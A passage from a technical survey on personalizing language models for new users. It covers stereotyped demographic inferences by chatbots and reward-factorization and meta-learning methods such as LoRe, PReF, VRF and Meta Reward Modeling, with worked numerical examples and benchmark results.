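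The cases with untampered data are more relevant, because a real language model's errors are not random. On holiday destinations, choices generated by Qwen 3 raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5%, depending on how many of them the recommender trained on, although the interval for the largest set includes zero. GPT-4o's choices lowered regret on the same survey by 1.7% to 3.8%. For immigration applicants, the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from zero, and the large gains occurred only for vaccines.

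Their mathematical analysis traces the harm to one quantity:

$$B_0 = \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^\star \rVert_{A_0}$$

$B_0$ is the distance between the prior's weights $\theta_0$ and the true weights $\theta^\star$, scaled up by $A_0$, which grows with the amount of invented data. The same error therefore does more damage when the recommender is more certain. In each survey, the language models with smaller estimated values of $B_0$ gave larger reductions in regret. But computing the estimate requires real users' choices, which a new service doesn't have, so the service can't use it as an early warning. A check can also go out of date when the model changes. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from about nine months earlier had produced larger gains on all three surveys than the newer one.

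A developer who can't check the prior can at least limit its influence. *ParetoBandit* (2026) studies this for a system that sends each query to one of several language models. Tens of observations override a weak prior, which limits both the harm from a bad prior and the benefit from a good one. A strong prior keeps its influence for hundreds of observations. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) proposes weighting a model's predictions by how well calibrated they prove to be, and reducing that weight as real data arrive.

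### What chatbots assume without being asked

In these experiments, researchers chose which facts about a user the model saw, and the prior was a set of numbers that anyone could inspect. A chatbot can also form assumptions about a user from passing remarks.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 artificial conversations to study what three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, infer about a user's group. The 13 groups were defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. The user either stated their group in the first message or gave no personal details, then asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal activity.

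The probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations when they gave no personal details but mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly for the user's race, but the assumption appeared in their responses to other requests. For example, when the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

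Stating one's identity helped but did not always prevent misjudgment. When white users discussed topics stereotypical of another race, the probe on Gemma detected the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened to non-binary users who discussed stereotypically male or female topics. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which the user had stated their gender.

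When a user had stated their group, pushing the model's internal activity back towards that group worked well to correct a wrong assumption. But when the user had stated nothing, pushing towards "no information" to prevent an assumption instead made the answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

Most people give much weaker hints than six stereotypes in a row. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested milder ones: first names, African American English, an explicit label or earlier conversations by real people. They sent 14.8 million prompts to two small open models and GPT-5.2, asking for medical, salary or legal advice in cases where race and gender should make no difference. They measured how each hint changed the answers and then correlated those changes.

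The models reacted more to the form of the hint than to the user's group. The changes for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of hint was the same, compared with only 0.66 for different types of hint within the same group. With names and real conversations, the correlation between the two groups was about 0.99, so an experiment that used only names would find little difference by race. Explicit labels separated the groups more. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also reports stronger bias from highly explicit cues and notes that such cues may be unnatural.

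This makes it harder to say that a model "inferred" a user's race, since it may have reacted to the wording alone. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of the problem with matched dialogues that differ only in whether they contain identity cues or neutral remarks in their place.

### When the assumption reaches the answer

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) examined chatbots' advice on where to study and where to live, two decisions in which a wrong assumption could matter. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots. The requests indicated that the user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian through dialect, through things associated with a group, or through a plain statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black". The researchers then used official statistics to calculate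 the share of people of that race in the recommended universities and neighbourhoods.

Stating the user's race outright had the largest effect. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect made little difference. The researchers also asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. When a prompt gave no hint of race, the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended had 12.5% Black residents on average. When the prompt pointed to a Black user, the share was 36.5% if the model answered that race had played a part and 17.1% if it answered that race had not. Not every model showed such a gap on both tasks. The universities that GPT-4o Mini recommended were 11.2% Black on average both when the prompt gave no hint of race and when it pointed to a Black user but the model answered that race had played no part.

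No real person judged these recommendations, so the figures show that they changed but not whether they suited anyone. A user who mentions being Black hasn't asked for a mostly Black neighbourhood. Even if they want one, the model may suggest only a narrow selection. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users who stated their race were home to just 7.8% of the cities' Black residents.

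Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, on which information about the user should have no effect. For example, one question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he gets an unexpected promotion, which shouldn't depend on who is asking. The test had 42 questions, and human reviewers helped remove nine whose answers might depend on the user. The researchers then put a user profile in the model's memory. They wrote 30 profiles, each in an advantaged version with money and connections and a disadvantaged version without them.

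| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

In 11 of the 15 models, both versions of the profile changed the score significantly, and in ten of those the score fell. Fang and colleagues emphasize the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, which was significant in seven models and favored advantaged users in all of them except Qwen2.5 7B. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, adding either profile lowered the score far more than switching between the two did. Llama's score fell 20 points for advantaged users and less than three points further for disadvantaged ones. This is a simple form of over-personalization, in which the model uses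 information about the user on a question that has nothing to do with them.

Fang and colleagues also trained two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles, using 500 examples. The gap between the two kinds of user shrank in both models. For Qwen-3-1.7B, it fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. For Gemma-2-2B, it reversed, going from 5.5 points to 2.3 in the other direction. Both models became worse at following instructions.

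### Should a system use group information when it knows nothing else?

A response can favor some groups even when the system has no group information. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the default recommendations already resembled those given to White users. Everyone else had to disclose more to get recommendations that reflected their background. By this argument, a system that ignores identity serves some users worse because they differ from its default.

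A developer who looks only at the total number of satisfied users also has a statistical reason to base assumptions on groups. For example, 100 users might be split equally between two groups, with 70% of group A and 30% of group B wanting a technical answer and the rest wanting a plain one. Giving everyone the technical answer would satisfy 35 people in A and 15 in B, for a total of 50. Giving group B the plain answer instead would satisfy 35 people in each group, for a total of 70.

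The improved total doesn't show who is worse off. The 15 people in B who want a technical answer would have received one from the default, but now they don't because of what other members of their group want. If other services make the same assumption, they will misjudge the same people. MirageBench tests for this kind of failure by comparing stereotypical with counter-stereotypical personas.

How long the mistake lasts depends on how confident the system is. Suppose that each choice a user makes reflects their real preference 80% of the time. If the system starts with the correct 30% probability that a member of B wants technical answers, one choice of a technical answer raises it to 63%, and the system switches to technical answers. If the system wrongly starts at 2%, the user has to make three such choices in a row to raise the probability to 57%. With an accurate group prior, an atypical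 user gets one bad answer. The narrow ranges that Arcanjo and colleagues got from their model suggest that a language model's assumptions could lead to more.

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that guessing unspoken preferences from race is akin to discrimination. They point to redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minority residents outside certain areas of American cities. A housing recommender that steers people by race could reinforce that segregation even if it were right about each group's average preferences. This objection is much weaker against using someone's travel pass to predict how they cross London.

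Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use identity when the user wants it to, make neutral assumptions otherwise, and tell the user which it has done. Neutral assumptions are difficult because, in their own results, the response to a user who reveals nothing already fits White users best. Telling users about an assumption would let an atypical user correct it, but the chatbots they tested disclosed little. When the hint was implicit, the chatbots acknowledged considering race in at most 7.7% of cases.

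## How can a few comparisons reveal what a new user values?

A new user's choice between two drafts helps only if the system can predict from it which later drafts they will prefer. A reward model could learn to do this from that user's choices alone, but Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that this took more than 500 comparisons from one person. Reward factorization instead learns a small set of reward components from many earlier users' choices, then estimates only how much weight the new user gives to each.

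### A reward built from shared components

The reward of user $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ on component $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives to that component. The scores are the same for all users, but the weights can differ.

Training finds the components in the data, so they don't have to match criteria that people have words for. Suppose one component measures formality and another measures length. If we replace them with "formality plus length" and "formality minus length" and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, every reward stays the same, so we can't tell from the data which pair is right.

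In a comparison, only the difference between the two responses' component scores matters. If $\Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma(w_u^\top \Delta)$$

Suppose there are two components and three equally likely kinds of user, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The system shows a pair with $\Delta = (2, -2)$, so the first response is better on the first component and worse on the second. The user picks the first response, and later makes the same choice on an identical comparison.

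| User's weights | Reward difference | Chance of picking the first response | Belief before | After one choice | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Because the three users were equally likely at first, the beliefs after one choice are the three chances divided by their sum, 1.50. For the second choice, the system multiplies these beliefs by the same chances and divides the products by their sum.

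Two identical choices nearly rule out the user with the opposite taste. But the balanced user is still plausible, because someone who is indifferent between the responses picks the first one half the time. It takes six identical choices in a row to bring the probability of a balanced user below 5%.

The choice of pair matters too. A pair with $\Delta = (2, 2)$ would reveal nothing here, because all three users would have a reward difference of 2 and the same 88% chance of picking the first response.

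Real users' weights don't come from a list of three, so a system usually looks for the single set of weights that best explains the choices. The regularized estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma(w^\top \Delta_i) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is now the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a single choice would push the weights towards infinity, because larger weights in the same direction always make that choice look more probable. With $\beta = 1$, one choice on the pair above gives weights of about (0.37, −0.37) and an 81% chance of the same choice next time. A second identical choice gives (0.49, −0.49) and 88%.

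The penalty has the same effect as a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\beta$. A user who hasn't answered anything therefore gets weights of zero, and the system gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. That is a worse starting point than the population average, so the system needs the first few answers just to match a reward model that needs no answers from the user.

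### How LoRe learns components and fits a new user

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, is one of the simplest versions of this idea. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$. They leave that model unchanged and learn a matrix $A$ that converts the list into component scores:

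$$\phi(x,y) = A\,e(x,y)$$

Training adjusts $A$ and all the earlier users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It averages the loss within each user first, so a person who made 500 choices counts no more than one who made five. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The researchers tried between 2 and 50 components and kept the number that worked best on validation data.

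For a new user, LoRe keeps $A$ fixed and fits only the weights, using the same loss. With eight components, it has to find seven numbers, because the eighth follows from the sum. Fitting a separate linear reward on the original list would require finding 4,096.

LoRe has no penalty on the weights. Requiring them to sum to 1 stops them from growing without limit, but the fit can still be overconfident after only a few choices. In the example, one choice makes (1, 0) the best-fitting weights, so a fit that runs to completion would treat the user as caring only about the first component. The Bayesian calculation still left a 41% chance that the user was one of the other two.

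The ban on negative weights also limits which users LoRe can describe. For example, a user who dislikes the first component and ignores the second has true weights (−1, 0), but the closest LoRe can get is (0, 1). For a pair with $\Delta = (2, 0)$, those weights give the first response a 50% chance of being chosen, although the user would choose it only 12% of the time. LoRe can avoid this by learning a separate component for the opposite taste, but then it has another weight to estimate.

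### How PReF chooses its comparisons

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, allows negative weights and selects which pairs of responses to show. Its training data is a table with a row for each earlier user and a column for each pair. Each filled cell shows which response that user chose.

Because the formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown component scores, training can settle on poor values of both. PReF therefore starts with a singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table as the sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern gives a first estimate of how strongly each user responds to one component and how much the two responses in each pair differ on it. A neural network then learns to predict the component scores from the text, so that it can also score responses no one has rated. Finally, training refines the network and the users' weights together,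 with a penalty on large weights. When the researchers removed the initial estimates or the penalty, results varied more between runs.

PReF estimates a new user's weights with the penalized formula above. To choose the next pair, it calculates how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction in the space of components:

$$H = \beta I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$$

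Here $p_i$ is the probability that the current weights assign to the user's choice on pair $i$. A choice the system could easily have predicted adds little to $H$. PReF then looks for the pair with the highest value of

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1} \Delta}$$

which measures how wrong the predicted reward difference could still be.

In the two-component example with $\beta = 1$, repeating the pair (2, −2) after one choice would score 1.90, while the pair (2, 2) would score 2.83. PReF would therefore choose (2, 2) next, although that pair revealed nothing about the three users above. PReF's prior allows for users who dislike both components, so the user's choice on (2, 2) is uncertain, whereas the three-user prior excluded such users. Reducing this kind of uncertainty is related to maximizing information gain, but the two rules can pick different pairs.

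Once PReF has selected a difference to test, it can generate two responses that differ in roughly that way. In the researchers' test, 15 pairs chosen by this rule did as well as more than 40 random ones.

### How accurate are the predictions?

PRISM is the main test on real people's preferences. It covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored the models' responses, described their own values, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Researchers usually turn the scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored response in an exchange with the lowest. PRISM is a good test of cold start because it covers many people but has little data on each.

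Two other common datasets are Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. Reddit TL;DR contains annotators' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Only 40 annotators made enough choices to be useful here, but they made about 4,000 each. PersonalLLM is partly synthetic. It has real prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models have scored every response. Each simulated user is a random mixture of those reward models.

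Bose and colleagues split each dataset into earlier users and new users. On PRISM, with an average of 3.9 comparisons from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their other choices, compared with 61.0% for one shared reward. Two other methods for adapting to users, VPL and PAL, did worse than the shared reward. VPL uses a neural network to summarize a user's choices as a list of numbers, and PAL places each user at an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. LoRe's accuracy also rose steadily with the number of comparisons on all three datasets, while VPL and PAL barely improved.

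A gain of ten points from about four comparisons is surprisingly large, and Lee and colleagues did not reproduce it when they reran LoRe. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly in the two studies.

| Dataset | Original test: shared reward | Original test: LoRe | Rerun: shared reward | Rerun: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
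| Reddit TL;DR, 150 choices per earlier user | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

In the rerun, LoRe had more comparisons per new PRISM user, 9.6 on average, but still did no better than the shared reward. Lee and colleagues trained all of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whereas the original test used the fixed output of an existing reward model. They also selected different PRISM participants and were testing LoRe as a rival to their own method. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but a company could not count on LoRe to deliver the original ten-point gain.

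The original gain may also have come from learning several components, which could improve the reward for everyone even if the weights capture little about the individual. Reward Basis Decomposition gave a reason to suspect this, since on PRISM a reward fitted to another user predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own reward did. Running LoRe with each user's weights swapped for another user's would test whether the gain depends on individual weights.

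PReF's results look stronger, but they come from simulated users, even on PRISM. PReF requires many people to judge the same pair of responses, and PRISM's participants each had their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o choose on the participants' behalf, using their real profiles. Fifty simulated participants judged each pair, which produced about 110,000 choices.

A language model acting as judge compared personalized responses with ordinary ones. For the simulated PRISM users, it preferred PReF's responses 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. It preferred responses from a model simply given the instructions that participants had written for their ideal assistant 61.9% of the time.

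They also built a dataset called Attributes, with 84 simulated users who each have two traits, such as preferring concise and formal responses. The win rates below are for new users:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF is no better than VPL at five answers, but it keeps improving after VPL stops. Most of the total benefit comes within the first ten answers. But these users are unusually easy to learn because each has exactly two traits, which a language model applies consistently. Real people's choices on PRISM are much harder to predict, with figures of around 60% in the rerun.

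### Keeping track of uncertainty

LoRe and PReF both summarize a new user as one set of weights, which doesn't indicate whether it is based on two comparisons or two hundred. PReF tracks its uncertainty and uses it to choose questions, but not to make predictions. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed variational reward factorization (VRF), which represents each user as a distribution.

The distribution isn't placed directly on the weights. VRF places users and components in a shared space of 64 dimensions and then derives the weights from the distances between them. For a new user, it works in three steps:

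1. A neural network converts each comparison into a bell curve over where the user might be in the space. An informative comparison should produce a narrow curve.
2. VRF combines the curves, giving more influence to the narrower ones. In one dimension, suppose one comparison places the user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another places them at 0 with a variance of 4. The combined position is 0.8, and the variance falls to 0.8.
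3. Every component has a bell curve of its own. VRF measures how far the user's curve is from each of these and gives closer components more weight.

The distance in the third step is

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\lVert \mu_u - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_u - \sigma_k \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of a curve, $\sigma$ is its width and $D$ is the number of dimensions. A softmax then turns the distances into weights that sum to 1. This gives uncertainty a smaller role than one might expect. If all the components had the same width, the second term would add the same amount to every distance, and the softmax would cancel it. A user the system knows almost nothing about would then get the same weights as a well-known user at the same position.

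VRF has a second way of being cautious, which acts on the prediction itself. It calculates how much the components disagree about a pair and moves the prediction towards 50% when they disagree strongly:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the weighted average of the components' score differences and $v$ is their weighted variance. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and score differences of 2 and −2, $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 3. The ordinary formula gives the first response a 73% chance, while this one gives it 66%.

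For a user with weights of (0.75, 0.25), this adjustment moves the prediction towards 50% by the same amount whether the weights are split because the system is unsure which component the user cares about, or because the user has shown over hundreds of choices that they care about both.

On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.6% of new users' choices correctly, compared with 60.8% for PAL, 60.2% for the shared reward and 59.7% for LoRe. Across one to nine comparisons per user, VRF's lead over PAL was largest with one, at 1.9 points. This fits the method's aim of helping most when data is scarcest, but the gains are small.

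VRF made a larger difference to how closely its predicted probabilities matched people's actual choices. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often people made those choices was 8.4 points for the shared reward and 2.7 for VRF. Log-loss fell from 0.686, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.635. The shared reward picked the right response 60% of the time, but its overconfidence when it was wrong cancelled most of that advantage in log-loss. On Reddit TL;DR, VRF narrowed the gap when each earlier user had supplied 100 choices, but not when they had supplied 150.

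On PRISM, VRF seems to benefit more from training that discounts pairs on which the components disagree than from its careful combination of a user's comparisons. When the researchers trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead, its accuracy on new users fell to 58.1%, below that of the shared reward. Replacing the second step with a plain average of the curves lowered accuracy by only one point.

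VRF is also fast, because it calculates a new user's weights in a single pass through the network. This takes 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment. These times exclude the time the language model needs to read the comparisons.

### What happens to a user whose tastes lie outside the components?

All of these methods assume that the new user's tastes are some mixture of the components. A more general description adds a remainder:

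$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi(x,y) + h_u(x,y)$$

Here $h_u$ is the part of the user's taste that no mixture can reproduce. More comparisons improve the estimate of $w_u$ but never reveal $h_u$, because the system cannot represent it.

Suppose the components cover formality and length, but a new user cares only about analogies. If analogies are unrelated to formality or length, the user's choices look random and the weights stay near zero. The user then gets something close to a generic response, which is disappointing but fairly harmless.

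The problem is worse if analogies correlate with something the system does measure, such as length. Explanations with analogies are often longer. If the response with the analogy is the longer one in 80% of the pairs, a user who always picks the analogy will pick the longer response 80% of the time. The system infers that the user prefers longer responses, and its confidence grows with more comparisons. It then writes longer answers, which may contain no analogies. If the user has to choose between a short response with an analogy and a long one without, the system predicts an 80% chance that they will pick the long one, but they always pick the short one.

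Adding components reduces the remainder, but it also means more weights to estimate from the same few answers. The trade-off is easiest to see if users give numerical ratings instead of choices. If the ratings contain random noise with variance $s^2$ and the questions cover the components evenly, the expected squared error is roughly

$$b_K^2 + \frac{s^2 K}{n}$$

where $b_K^2$ is the part of the user's individual taste that $K$ components cannot capture and $n$ is the number of ratings.

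Suppose each new component captures half of what the earlier ones miss, so that $b_K^2 = 2^{-K}$, and $s^2 = 1$. Ignoring the user's individual taste gives an error of 1. With five ratings, two components work best, with an error of 0.65. Five components would give 1.03, slightly worse than not personalizing. With 40 ratings, five components work best, and the error falls to 0.16. These figures are invented, and a penalty on large weights would soften the trade-off, but the best number of components should still grow as the user gives more ratings.

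The experiments broadly agree with this. With 40 comparisons per user, PReF gained little from more than six components. VRF did best with eight components on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR and twelve on PRISM, and slightly worse with more. In Lee and colleagues' rerun, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by the most diverse PersonalLLM users when it had 45 comparisons from each. For new users, with nine comparisons each, it predicted 81.1%, 9 points worse than the shared reward. Fitting too many weights to too few answers could explain that result, but so could poor tuning in the rerun.

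The popular synthetic datasets are much less useful for studying the remainder, because they contain almost none. Every PersonalLLM user is a mixture of the same ten reward models, so the assumption behind reward factorization is true by construction. New users in Attributes combine the same seven pairs of opposite traits as the earlier users. A stricter test would leave one trait, such as humour, out of training and then introduce new users who care about it.

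PReF's theoretical guarantee has the same gap. It says that the true weights lie within a certain distance of the estimate with high probability, which assumes that the user has true weights. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from PReF's small test with volunteers, in which some people almost always preferred the personalized response and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their components covered too few attributes to include anything the second group cared about. Those people may instead have had weak preferences, and the test results fit both explanations.

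### Does the system need the user's comparisons at all?

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) compares these methods with one that uses no labelled comparisons from the user. This method puts a summary of the user's past in the prompt and has a language model write 64 candidate responses. A small ranking model then picks one. It predicts how closely each candidate matches what the user would have written, using the language model's internal representations of the request, the user's profile and the candidate rather than reading the text again.

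The ranker learns from ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. During training, the researchers use it to score each candidate against a text the user wrote. They call the ranker factorized because the language model does the reading and the ranker does only the scoring, so unlike LoRe and PReF, it has no shared components with personal weights.

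The comparison used XRec, a set of Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews in which the task is to explain why a product or place suits a user. LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL and GPO each received labelled comparisons drawn from up to eight of the user's earlier reviews. GPO learns from many users how to use such examples. Each method chose a response from the same 64 candidates, and the table gives that response's ROUGE-L score.

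| Method | Uses the user's labelled comparisons | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | No | 0.2641 | 0.1906 | 0.1685 |
| VPL | Yes | 0.2628 | 0.1916 | 0.1697 |
| PAL | Yes | 0.2596 | 0.1902 | 0.1614 |
| PReF | Yes | 0.2598 | 0.1791 | 0.1526 |
| LoRe | Yes | 0.2503 | 0.1798 | 0.1544 |
| GPO | Yes | 0.2690 | 0.1957 | 0.1743 |

The ranker roughly tied with VPL, beat the two reward-factorization methods, and came second, about 0.005 behind GPO on each dataset. For comparison, another method that picked almost at random scored 0.1962, 0.1687 and 0.1381.

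Ma and colleagues then ran the swap test that would be useful for LoRe on PRISM, giving each user another user's weights or examples. The score of the chosen response changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The methods clearly beat random selection, so they had learned something about which candidates were good, but almost none of it was specific to the user.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to how they produced the candidates. The language model had already seen the user's profile, so it adapted every candidate to the user before the selection began, and the selector only had to judge which one was closest to what the user would have written. If they are right, a good description of the user in the prompt can make a handful of comparisons redundant.

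This is weaker evidence about a system that starts without a description of the user. XRec reports between 18 and 25 past interactions for each user, and the profile summarizes what those users are like. A new user has no such history, so comparisons may be the only personal evidence the system can get.

The labels are also a problem. The researchers counted whichever candidate shared more wording with the user's own review as the preferred one, so nobody in this experiment chose between two responses. But people don't always want an assistant to write as they do. The patient with back pain might describe the problem in vague, anxious sentences and still prefer a calm, orderly reply. A ranker trained on word overlap would favour the wrong candidate for this patient, while a single choice between two replies would be evidence of what they wanted to read.

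## How is a model trained to adapt to a new user from a handful of examples?

LoRe and PReF learn reward components from earlier users, but they are not trained to predict a new user's choices from a few examples, which is what they are later used to do. Meta-learning trains a model directly on that task.

Each earlier user becomes one task. Suppose a user has made ten comparisons. Training reveals two of them, the support set, and the system adapts to the user with those alone. It then predicts the other eight, the query set, and its errors there determine how the shared parameters change. In symbols, training looks for the shared parameters $\theta$ that minimize

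$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(Q_u \,;\, \mathrm{Adapt}_\theta(S_u)\big)\Big]$$

where $S_u$ is user $u$'s support set, $Q_u$ is the query set and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss. Memorizing the support choices gains nothing, because the loss counts only the query set. The methods differ mainly in what $\mathrm{Adapt}$ does. It can turn the choices into a vector, adjust a few weights, or simply place the choices in the prompt.

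### Turning choices into a vector

The vector approach came first. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, one of the rivals in the tests of LoRe and PReF. An encoder network reads a user's choices and outputs a bell curve over a vector $z$, which stands for whatever makes this user different. The reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same response can score differently for different people. Training maximizes

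$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid S_u)}\big[\log p(c \mid x, y_1, y_2, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid S_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the user's choice on a comparison, $q$ is the distribution from the encoder, and $p(z)$ is a prior distribution shared by all users. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second penalizes the model for moving a user's distribution away from the prior, so $z$ should carry information about the user only when it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

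With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to show the encoder each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's other choices. For a new user, the encoder needs only one pass over their choices, and the system can store the resulting vector.

The tests used very few kinds of user. UltraFeedback is a dataset that scores responses separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so the researchers created one user who always picks the more helpful response and another who always picks the more honest one. They kept only the comparisons on which the two disagree. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of these users' choices correctly, while a shared reward predicted 49.8%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. One reliable choice is enough to tell two opposed users apart, so the two-user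 test is much easier for the encoder than a real population would be.

VPL can fail to distinguish between users. If a shared reward predicts nearly as well as a personal one, using $z$ improves predictions only slightly but still incurs the penalty, so the loss is lowest when every user gets almost the same curve. This may be why VPL did poorly in later comparisons. In the Meta Reward Modeling experiments described next, it predicted 64.0% of new PRISM users' choices, while a shared reward predicted 64.2%. The researchers who ran those experiments were promoting a rival method, but LoRe's tests gave a similar result.

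### Learning a starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, published Meta Reward Modeling in January 2026. Like reward factorization, it scores a response with a weighted sum of shared base functions. The difference is that it also learns $w_0$, the weights from which every new user starts. In the inner loop, the system adapts $w_0$ to a user with one gradient step on the support set:

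$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_0 ; S_u)$$

As an example, a model has two base functions, starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. The user picks a response that scores 2 points higher than the alternative on the first function and 2 points lower on the second. The starting weights give that choice a 50% chance. One step moves the weights to (0.6, 0.4), which raises the chance to 60%. If the user had picked the other response, the weights would have moved to (0.4, 0.6).

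The outer loop computes the loss of $w_u$ on the query set, then changes $w_0$ and the base functions to reduce it. Training therefore favors a starting point that leads to good predictions after the step, and it can also adjust how much a single choice changes those predictions. If the base functions doubled all their scores in the example, a step with the same learning rate would raise the chance from 50% to 83% instead of 60%. A user who has made no choices gets $w_0$, which already reflects earlier users, whereas PReF starts such a user at zero.

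To keep the majority from dominating the training, Cai and colleagues give more weight to users whom the system still predicts badly after adapting. They replace the sum of the users' losses $L_u$ with

$$\sum_u \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_u$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that separates the harder users in a batch from the easier ones and $\gamma$ sets how sharp the separation is. If two users have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, with $\tau = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The main experiments updated the model on just two users at a time, so "hard to learn" meant harder than one other person.

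They tested on 1,287 PRISM users and 40 Reddit TL;DR annotators, training on half of each group and adapting to the other half. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, 100 choices per earlier user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |
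| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embedding | 65.2 | 69.6 |

The last row gives the headline result, but most of the rival methods used the older embedding (the list of numbers that represents each response). The row above is a fairer comparison, and there the method beats the shared reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit.

It isn't clear how much of even that gain comes from adapting to individuals. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second base function helped only slightly, and adding more made little difference. With one base function, a user's weight scales all the scores, but as long as it is positive it can't change which of two responses ranks higher. Everyone gets the same predictions, so the slight gain from the second function is about all that personal weights could have added. The adaptation step on PRISM was also small, because the researchers used the Adam optimizer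 with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam's first step changes each weight by at most about that much. Unless the base functions produce very large scores, two users would end up with nearly identical rewards. Giving each user someone else's weights would show how much of the gain comes from personal adaptation, as it did for the methods that Ma and colleagues tested.

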